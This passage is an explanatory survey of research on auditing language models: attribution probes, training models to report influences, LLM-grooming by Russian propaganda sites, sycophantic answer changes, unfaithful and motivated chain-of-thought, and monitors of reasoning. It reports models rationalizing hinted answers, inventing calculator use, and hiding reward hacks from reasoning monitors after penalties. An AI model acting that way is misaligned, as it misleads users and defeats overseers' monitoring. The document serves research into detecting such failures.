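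The result also depends on what replaces the deleted text. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, replaced individual words in prompts for small open models and ranked the words by how much the answer changed. Two rankings made with different random replacements had an average correlation of only 0.59 to 0.71. Their method estimates influence from the model's attention weights in a few milliseconds, without rerunning the model. It predicted the effects of one set of replacements 77% to 96% as well as the other set did, so it is a reasonable way to choose which words to test.

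### Prompt or memory

An auditor can delete a passage for one run but can't do the same to a fact in the model's weights. Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, instead trained a probe to tell which of the two an answer came from. They built a dataset called AttriWiki in which each answer had only one possible source:

1. They chose a name from a Wikipedia passage and checked whether the model could supply it without the passage.
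2. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so that the model had to answer from memory.
3. If it could not, they left the name in, so that the model had to read it from the prompt.
4. They recorded the model's activations as it answered and trained the probe on them.

On three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the probe scored up to 0.96 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording alone was enough to identify some cases but far from all. Without further training, the probe was 94% to nearly 100% accurate on two other sets of questions. Its score fell to 0.72 when an unrelated paragraph happened to contain the right answer.

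Models made more mistakes when they used the wrong source. Errors rose by up to about 70% when a model relied on an irrelevant passage instead of its memory, and by about 30% when it relied on memory instead of a passage it needed. Many answers were wrong even when the model used the right source.

When the passage and the model's memory both contained the answer, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. The probe is meant to detect which source the model used. A removal test, which checks whether the model needed the passage, would often give the opposite result because the model could still answer from memory. Boer and colleagues take the 87.1% as a sign that the probe detects more than whether the model has stored a fact. But they could not independently check these attributions, because every example they trained the probe on had a single source.

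### Teaching a model to report what it used

Most users will never run a removal test, but a chatbot could tell them what its answer depended on. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models report this accurately and introduces CREDIT, a training method meant to make these reports more accurate.

They first needed to know which suggestions had really changed an answer. Suppose a user suggests the answer $a_s$ and the model then answers $a$. The researchers ran the model four more times without the suggestion and counted how often it gave $a_s$ anyway. If that count is $c$, the label is

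$$\text{influence} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = a_s \text{ and } c \le 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } a \ne a_s \text{ or } c \ge 3 \end{cases}$$

They left out the unclear cases, where the model agreed with the suggestion and $c$ was 2. If a user insists that the pesticide is harmless and the model agrees, but calls it safe in none of the four reruns, the remark influenced the answer. If the model calls it safe in all four, the user happened to agree with the model.

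Eleven leading models did poorly at reporting whether a user's suggestion had changed their answer. Nine of them credited the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed the answer. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, credited it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference. Each model's score was the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of case, so guessing would score 0.50, and no model scored above 0.66.

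CREDIT has a model answer questions and end each reply with a line stating what it relied on. The method then replaces that line with one that matches the label, keeps the rest of the reply, and fine-tunes the model on the edited replies. For Qwen3-8B, an open model, this raised the score from 0.49 to 0.86. Before training, the model never disclosed an influential suggestion. Afterwards, it failed to disclose 14% of influential suggestions and wrongly credited 14% of the suggestions that had no influence. Three other open models reached scores of 0.85 to 0.90. Training Qwen3-8B on shuffled labels left its score at 0.50, so the improvement came from more than learning the format of the line.

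Part of that score is easy to get, because a model that repeats a user's wrong answer was probably influenced by it. Users learn more when the report distinguishes which of the answers that agree with them were influenced by them. On answers that agree with the user alone, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49 to 0.77.

The improvement also depended on where the information appeared. The score rose only from 0.62 to 0.63 for notes in the system prompt, where the company running a chatbot puts its instructions. This is a serious gap for an auditor, because a pesticide seller could run its own chatbot and put the safety claim in its system prompt.

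Zhou and colleagues caution that their labels measure dependence, not internal reliance. A suggestion can reinforce an answer that the model would have given anyway, and in that case CREDIT trains the model to report that it relied on nothing. An accurate report also doesn't show that the model can observe its own workings, because it may have learned to estimate which questions it could answer alone. The report is best treated as a prediction of a removal test's result, which an auditor can check by running the test.

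### The shape of a failed answer

A chatbot can retrieve the right page and still answer wrongly. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) used attribution graphs to look for the reason. They gave Llama 3 8B questions that required combining facts from several passages, and built graphs for 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each of three question sets. They then combined the features at each word and measured the shape of the resulting network, rather than interpreting individual features.

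Graphs for right answers had longer paths and more connections, and a single hub was less likely to dominate them. A program trained on the graphs was on average 11.5% more accurate than the model itself at predicting whether the model's answers were right.

The researchers then mixed useful passages with distracting ones. In the graphs for wrong answers, the question connected more strongly to wording from the retrieved text, while in the graphs for right answers, the words of the question connected more strongly to one another. The researchers conclude that the model answers wrongly when it relies on text that superficially matches a question it has not properly processed. They adjusted its attention to favour the question over the retrieved text in the early layers and to keep the question influential later. Accuracy on 667 questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%.

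If they are right, an auditor should not assume that an answer is well grounded because it draws heavily on retrieved text. But the graphs were labelled by whether the answer was right, not by whether the model integrated the evidence. The model could have given some right answers from memory, and harder questions might produce both shorter paths and more mistakes. A more direct test would change a fact in one passage and check whether the answer changes to match, as it did when researchers swapped Texas for California. Researchers could then train the program on the results.

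### The dispute over Russian propaganda

Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. It asked each chatbot about each claim three times, using a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the false claim, and 56 answers linked to the network's stories.

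NewsGuard concluded that the Pravda network was deliberately targeting AI. The network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024 but had few human readers. One of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, analysed 416 answers from four chatbots and reached a different conclusion. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim and 8% cited Pravda. The chatbots cited Pravda only when asked narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia, and not when asked broad questions about well-known claims. The researchers blame data voids, which are topics that reliable sources have barely covered.

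The gap between 34% and 5% partly reflects different methods. Alyukov and colleagues asked neutral yes-or-no questions, while two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts were leading or malicious. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a note of caution.

The disagreement about the cause is harder to settle because both explanations predict the same answers. Suppose only Pravda has written about a supposed laboratory. A chatbot searches for it, finds Pravda's page and repeats the claim. This would happen whether the network wrote the page for chatbots to find or was just translating everything in the Russian state media. Even a deliberate campaign should succeed mainly on topics that few other sources cover, so finding citations only on narrow topics doesn't rule out a deliberate campaign.

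Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids. They argue that such a campaign would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas the Pravda network republishes material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered it. That is some evidence about the network's strategy, but bulk publishing could also be an easy way to fill voids that nobody can predict. A Lawfare article describes both laundered claims that fill data voids and deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems, and the same page could be an example of both.

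The right remedy depends on the explanation. If seeding is the main problem, AI companies should block the network and watch for its new sites. If the main problem is a lack of good sources, another bad site can take the place of one that is blocked. Alyukov and colleagues therefore recommend warnings on poorly covered topics and more support for reliable reporting.

A removal test can help choose between them. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI, a group that studies disinformation, asked two models about topics in known data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of relevant answers, though Claude flagged or contradicted the claim far more often. GDI then blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches. Those sites had appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers and now appeared for only 1, but the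 number of answers that agreed with the claim did not clearly change (10 compared with 13).

The sample is too small to establish that blocking has no effect. If the result holds up, the most likely reason is that other pages carried the same claims. NewsGuard had warned of this, because Pravda mostly republishes material from elsewhere. Mistral's answers also varied when it was asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, ranging from finding no evidence to stating it as fact. An auditor would therefore need several runs with and without the blocked sites.

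A chatbot might also repeat a claim it learned in training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) points out that blocking a site can stop a chatbot from retrieving it but cannot remove what the model already learned from it. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in a public web archive that many developers use for training. DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned from these pages because the large open model it used predates most of them. An auditor could begin by turning off a chatbot's web search. If the chatbot still repeats the claim, the claim is probably in its weights.

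More recent evidence fits neither explanation well. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian-language answers but only 4.0% of Latvian ones. Pravda accounted for 1% of those citations, which is hard to reconcile with successful seeding by that network. The citations were most common on well-documented topics, so data voids can't be the main cause either. The researchers mostly blame how assistants select sources in Russian, which the companies could change.

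An assistant can cite a source without adopting its claims, and the Latvian answers were generally factual. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reports that leading chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier studies suggested. When the chatbots present the Kremlin's view, they question it more than half the time.

### Persuasion over several turns

A user can also change a model's answer gradually. Suppose the model first warns that the pesticide may harm farm workers. The user describes a reassuring study, and the model concedes that the risk is "probably small". The user then complains that the model is being overcautious, and the model calls the pesticide safe.

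Removing the study from this conversation is harder than removing a retrieved page, because the model's concession is still in the prompt. The auditor can leave the concession there, which measures the study's direct effect on the final answer, or have the model rewrite its later replies, which also captures the effect that passed through them. Suppose the probability of "safe" is 0.90 in the full conversation. Without the study, it is 0.80 if the concession stays and 0.30 if the model rewrites its replies. The study's total effect is then 0.60, of which 0.10 is direct and 0.50 comes from the model building on its own earlier replies.

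Even the second test is imperfect, because the user was complaining about a reply that may no longer exist. CREDIT does not solve this problem, because Zhou and colleagues tested suggestions within a single prompt, not arguments spread over a conversation.

An auditor may also want to know whether the model changed its belief or merely complied. The conversation does not alter the weights, so the model will start the next one with the same dispositions unless the chatbot saves notes for later conversations or developers train the model on the transcripts.

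Within the conversation, a model that calls the pesticide safe may be treating the claim as true or just saying what the user wants to hear. To find out which, the auditor can ask for something that depends on the claim but doesn't prompt the model to agree with the user, such as a list of protective equipment for the workers. If the model still lists a respirator, it is probably just saying what the user wants to hear. If it drops the respirator, it is treating the claim as true, at least for now.

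The auditor can then separate the study from the user's wishes by changing one at a time:

| Change to the conversation | If the study persuaded the model | If the model is complying |
|---|---|---|
| The study turns out to be fraudulent, but the user remains confident | It becomes less sure | It still says "safe" |
| The study stands, but the user now has doubts | It still says "safe" | It becomes less sure |

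Probes have not settled whether a model believes the user's answer after switching to it. In tests by Ying and colleagues, ordinary truth probes barely separated switched answers from honest ones. The models may have come to represent the user's answer as true, or the probes may have missed the difference. A probe trained on switched answers did separate the two, but it could have been detecting pressure from the user rather than the model's disbelief.

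A belief's resistance to persuasion doesn't show that it is well grounded either. The belief about cakes that Slocum and colleagues planted also survived argument, though it rested only on invented documents.

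## Auditing for motivated reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before the final answer. Suppose a user insists that the pesticide is harmless, and the hint model agrees after writing three paragraphs that discuss toxicology trials but never mention the user's opinion. If the model would have answered differently without that opinion, its reasoning is motivated, because it uses the trials to justify an answer that the opinion had already determined.

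Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, turn this idea into a test. They ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that favours one option, and sort the results into three categories:

| Category | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | A different option | The hinted option |
| Aligned | The hinted option | The hinted option |
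| Resistant | A different option | The same different option |

Resistant answers are easy to recognize because they contradict the hint. But motivated and aligned answers both agree with it, and the reasoning written before them can be the same too. Given the user's remark, the trial model would also write about trials and call the pesticide safe, but its answer would be aligned. An auditor who reads only that conversation can't tell the trial model from the hint model.

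### A calculation done backwards

In one case, Lindsey and colleagues could see the hint affecting the model's internal computation. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. That is wrong whether the angle is in radians, where the cosine is about 0.76, or in degrees, where it is about 0.92.

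In the attribution graph, features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 led to features for dividing by 5, which led to 0.8. The model had worked backwards from the suggested answer to a step that would produce it. Suppressing any of these groups of features made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's number, the model's reasoning ended at the new number instead.

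Lindsey and colleagues ran the same check on a problem the model could solve, which involved the square root of 0.64. The model always calculated the root correctly and reached the right answer whatever the user suggested, despite some second-guessing. In a third case, the model had to find the cosine without a suggested answer. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation. The researchers call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for the truth.

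One common test of written reasoning would probably miss cases where the model works backward from a hint. An auditor could change 0.8 to 0.6 in the model's reasoning and see whether the answer changes to 3. If it did, the auditor might conclude that the answer depended on the written steps. That would be true in a sense, but the hint had already determined those steps, so the auditor also has to test what produced them.

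Unlike most auditors, the researchers already suspected what they would find. The graph also doesn't explain why the model used the hint at all, because the method takes the model's attention as given.

### How often models leave out the cause

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin cite 2025 work by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and others on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two models trained to reason at length. Both models often failed to mention misleading hints that had influenced them. More recently, Zhou and colleagues found much the same in most of the leading models they tested.

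Reasoning models may still be more faithful than ordinary ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, but the comparison used only one kind of hint and one set of questions.

Hints are convenient because researchers know what the model should have mentioned, but models also rationalize without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" A consistent model should answer yes to one and no to the other.

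Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, sometimes gave inconsistent answers when a question was reversed. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, it compared hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 tries. When asked whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 tries. In one of these incorrect answers, its stated reason was that "south of" is not meaningful for places on different continents.

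Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Its answers to that type of question leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
3. It did worse on the question where the right answer went against that lean.

By this standard, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a low limit on reasoning length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with a higher limit, because it sometimes invented reasons for an answer when it had declined to answer under the lower limit. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

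The researchers acknowledge that rewording a question might instead change which facts a model recalls, and that those facts might legitimately support a different answer. But they found that models altered facts systematically, for example by giving a film a different release date in each version so that the answer could stay the same. Probes could also partly detect the models' bias before the reasoning began. These findings make rationalization the more likely explanation for many of the pairs, but the researchers say they have not established the direction of causation.

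The low rates for the best models are slightly less reassuring than they look, because the test detects only contradictions between two answers. A model that chose a wrong answer for a bad reason would still pass if it defended that answer in both versions.

### Probing before and after the reasoning

Mirtaheri and Belkin looked for the missing cause in the activations. They tested Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B on four sets of questions covering general knowledge, science, algebra and common sense. For every option of every question, they wrote prompts with three kinds of hint:

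- a sentence stating that an expert favours the option
- an earlier reply, apparently from the model itself, that had already chosen the option
- a tag in the prompt that labelled the option as correct

The earlier reply changed the models' answers most often, and the tag changed them least often. The models followed hints least often on algebra and most often on common sense, where there is usually less to calculate. Gemma, the smallest model, followed hints more often than the other two.

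For the expert and tag hints, the researchers then discarded every response whose reasoning contained "hint", "expert" or "metadata", so that the probes had to work where the reasoning was silent. Their probe compares a new activation $x$ with labelled activations $x'$ from other questions, using the similarity

$$K(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sqrt{(x - x')^{\top} M (x - x')}\right)$$

Here $M$ is a matrix that gives more weight to the directions that best predict the label, and $L$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The probe learns $M$ in repeated rounds and predicts the label from the weighted similarities.

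For comparison, they used GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, as a monitor to read the first model's reasoning and look for problems. The monitor received the whole prompt with an explanation of the hint, plus the first model's reasoning and answer, and had to judge whether that model would have answered differently without the hint.

| When the probe reads the activations | What it must tell apart | Result |
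|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | Motivated from aligned | About as accurate as the monitor |
| Before any reasoning | Motivated from all other cases | AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82 |
| After the reasoning | Motivated from aligned | More accurate than the monitor, though only narrowly for Llama |

More surprisingly, before the model has written a word, a probe on its activations can predict whether the hint will change its answer about as well as the monitor can from the whole text. A developer could therefore stop a motivated answer before the model generates its reasoning. With an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82, though, the probe would raise many false alarms, so it is better suited to choosing which answers to check with a removal test.

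Another probe predicted which option the hint had favoured. When Qwen answered the general knowledge questions with the expert hint, the probe's accuracy at layer 20 was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and rose to 0.95 near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hinted option as it approaches its answer, even when the text never mentions the hint.

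The probe behind that U-shaped curve could also identify the hinted option at the end of the reasoning when the model had rejected it. A model that rejects the hint may also return to it, perhaps to rule it out. So a trace of the user's opinion in the hint model's activations would not prove that the opinion had decided the answer.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that these results extend to ordinary conversations. It tested explanations of a model's behaviour with counterfactual experiments and found that interpretability tools gave no advantage over reading the transcript. This held even for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, one of the models on which Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes had beaten the monitor. The two results are compatible because Mirtaheri and Belkin trained their probes on thousands of examples of a known hint, while an auditor of ordinary conversations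 does not know which influence to look for.

### Comparing the circuit with the text

Instead of training a probe on one kind of hint, an auditor could check whether the model's computation matches its written steps. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, do this with a method called CIE-Scorer:

1. Pick a few important tokens in each sentence of the reasoning. These are tokens the model was unsure about and whose replacement would change what follows.
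2. Build a small attribution graph for each sentence from those tokens, which is much cheaper than tracing all of them.
3. Describe each sentence twice, once by its graph and once by the average of the model's activations as it processes the sentence.
4. Link the sentences into two networks, one for each kind of description, and measure the distance $s$ between the networks. A large distance suggests unfaithful reasoning.

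They tested it on reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The table compares its accuracy with that of a language model that judged the text alone:

| Questions | CIE-Scorer | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.0% | 52.9% |
| Common misconceptions | 78.0% | 61.1% |
| Algebra | 77.0% | 73.7% |
| Biology | 78.0% | 70.2% |

Tests that edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes gave inconsistent results. One that cuts the reasoning short, for example, scored 35.2% on logic and 72.4% on algebra. The backward calculation also suggests that showing an answer depends on the written steps doesn't establish that those steps are the real explanation.

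It is tempting to think that CIE-Scorer measures the gap between what a model computes and what it writes. But the researchers trained the system to produce the distance, using the loss

$$(1 - y)\, s + y \max(0,\, m - s)$$

where $y$ is 1 if people had labelled the reasoning unfaithful and $m$ is a minimum distance. Training shrinks the distance for reasoning labelled faithful and stretches it for the rest. The score is therefore a prediction of what human readers would conclude, made with help from the circuits. Those readers looked for visible signs, such as steps that seem to justify an answer after the fact. If the hint model's paragraphs about trials were convincing enough to fool them, they would have labelled the paragraphs faithful, and the system would have learned to agree.

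The score also transferred unevenly between subjects. A version trained on biology did as well on logic as one trained on logic, but versions mostly lost more than half of their performance when transferring to or from algebra. An auditor would want labels from removal tests, which don't depend on whether the text looks suspicious.

### When training supplies the motive

So far the motive has been in the prompt, where an auditor can delete it, but training can also create one. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. In five separate experiments, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, or for recommending risky options, safe options, immediate rewards or delayed rewards. They then gave each trained model written principles that required the opposite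 behaviour.

As training went on, the models followed the principles less and wrote increasingly strained arguments that they were following them. One model wrote that a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and so raise awareness of racism. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and the average rating rose in all five experiments. One of the researchers independently rated 50 examples and was within one point of Gemini's rating on 46.

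The prompts may have encouraged this, since in four of the five experiments Howe and Carroll asked the model for its own view of the right answer before it worked through the principles. When they simply told the models to follow the principles, the models complied more, but most still became worse over training. The researchers ran each experiment once.

They also found that seeing a model's reasoning can make a monitor worse. With the original Llama 3 8B as the monitor, they counted the answers it correctly flagged when it saw only the answer but approved when it also saw the reasoning. This number rose over training in every experiment. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the monitor, this happened for at most 2 of about 60 answers, but companies tend to use small monitors to save time and money.

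An auditor could use this weakness by running a low-compute monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and examining every case where the reasoning changed its verdict from bad to acceptable. This works when the answer alone reveals the problem, as with instructions for robbing a bank. It would not help with the pesticide, because the answer "it is safe" looks equally acceptable whatever reasoning produced it.

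The removal test needs adapting too. If training rewarded a model for recommending the manufacturer's products, no sentence in the prompt is responsible, so deleting the user's remarks changes nothing and the test would classify every answer as aligned. The auditor can instead compare versions of the model from before and after that training, which is how Howe and Carroll detected the change, but an outside auditor rarely has the earlier version.

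Howe and Carroll also distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. A model might accurately write out the steps it went through, but those steps might be biased towards a fixed conclusion. Suppose the model infers "the risk must be tiny" from "the label calls gloves optional" only because training rewarded reassuring answers. If it writes down that inference, its chain of thought is both faithful and motivated, and an auditor who checked only that the text matched the computation would approve it.

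### Penalizing the reasoning

Developers might respond by penalizing bad reasoning whenever they see it. Howe and Carroll cite work by Bowen Baker and others in which a model penalized this way learned to hide the reasoning but kept the behaviour.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), has since described a similar result from a training run in which a penalty for reward hacks accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks earn a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Over the run, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

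If hacks rose in proportion to the signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and silent hacks grew from about 11 to 46. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. However, the run was small and was not part of the training of any model that Google released.

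Given this result, an auditor should ask whether anyone trained the model on the content of its reasoning, and rely more on removal tests if so. For example, if a developer penalized the model for writing "the user thinks it's harmless, so I'll agree", the absence of such sentences would be weak evidence that user opinions have no effect.

Models may also write out less of their reasoning in future. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. A monitor can't examine steps that a model doesn't write down, but probes and removal tests would still work for anyone with the necessary access.

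### What the probe may be detecting

A probe that separates motivated answers from aligned ones could be detecting whether the hinted answer is correct rather than detecting a motive. Both kinds of prompt contain a hint, so the probe can't be relying on the hint's presence alone.

Suppose a model gets 70% of four-option questions right without a hint. Each question then produces one prompt whose hint matches the model's own answer and three whose hints do not. Among aligned cases, the hinted answer is right 70% of the time. Among motivated cases, it is right only 10% of the time if all hints are equally persuasive, because the correct option is among the three mismatched hints for only 30% of questions. A probe that detected nothing except whether the answer was right would have an AUROC of

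$$0.5 + \frac{0.9 - 0.3}{2} = 0.80$$

where 0.9 and 0.3 are the shares of wrong answers in the two groups. This would look like a good detector of motivated reasoning. It would fail on the most interesting case for an auditor, a model that gives a true answer for a bad reason.

Uncertainty is another signal that a probe might be detecting when it reads activations before the reasoning begins, since models presumably follow hints more often on hard questions. Detecting uncertainty helps predict which answers a hint could change, but it provides little evidence of what the model relied on in a particular answer.

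An auditor could test both possibilities. The auditor could compare only cases where the hinted answer is wrong, match them by how confident the model was without the hint, and see whether the probe still works. If the direction that the probe reads helps cause the model to change its answer, suppressing it should make the model return to its original answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that they do not know which features their probes use or whether those features cause the behaviour, and that models may process correct hints differently from misleading ones.

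The labels have a weakness of their own, because each depends on a single run without the hint. The researchers had the model choose its most likely token at every step, so the run gives the same result each time but conceals how close the decision was. Suppose the probability of the hinted answer changes as follows, and the single run always gives the more likely answer:

| Question | Without the hint | With the hint | Label |
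|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45 | 0.60 | Motivated |
| Second | 0.55 | 0.99 | Aligned |

The hint raised the probability three times as much on the question labelled "aligned". An auditor would see this from repeated runs, like those Zhou and colleagues used to assign their labels. Better still, the auditor could drop the categories and report the change in probability.

Even a perfect label would show only whether the model needed the hint, not whether it used it. Zhou and colleagues noted the same limit in their labels. In a case labeled motivated, the model may have treated the expert's opinion as evidence. The auditor could check this by varying the expert's credentials. If it did, its only fault would be leaving the expert out of its explanation, since relying on an expert is often reasonable.

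### Whether a motive requires a desire

Howe and Carroll take their definition of motivated reasoning from the psychologist Ziva Kunda. In people, it means having a desired outcome in mind and working towards it, for example by emphasizing the reasons in favour and playing down those against. Mirtaheri and Belkin's categories don't require a desired outcome, since they only compare two answers.

On a deflationary reading, reasoning is motivated if something other than the stated reasons determines the conclusion, and the reasons change to fit it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's reasoning in the cosine example meets both conditions, because changing the user's suggestion changed the intermediate step. A plausible explanation that involves no desire is that the model learned to continue ordinary text, where explanations nearly always support the answers they come with. Given an answer, it will therefore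 tend to write an explanation that leads there. This would fit the finding that hints worked best when they appeared to be the model's own earlier reply.

The case that a model has a desire is stronger after reinforcement learning. If a belief can be a disposition to treat something as true, a desire can be a disposition to bring something about by whatever means are available. Howe and Carroll's models reinterpreted whichever principles conflicted with the rewarded choice, which looks a little like such a disposition. But training had rewarded that choice directly, so habits of making it and of writing text that fits it would also explain the results.

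An auditor can test whether a model is fitting its reasons to the user's view or promoting a product, without settling whether the model really wants anything. Suppose a model tells a confident user that a pesticide is safe. The auditor could ask the same question as a worried user. If the model fits its reasons to whatever answer the user suggests, it should now give reasons for concern. If it has a trained tendency to promote the pesticide, it should give reasons to dismiss the worry, and it might also steer the user away from a competitor's product when nobody has mentioned safety.
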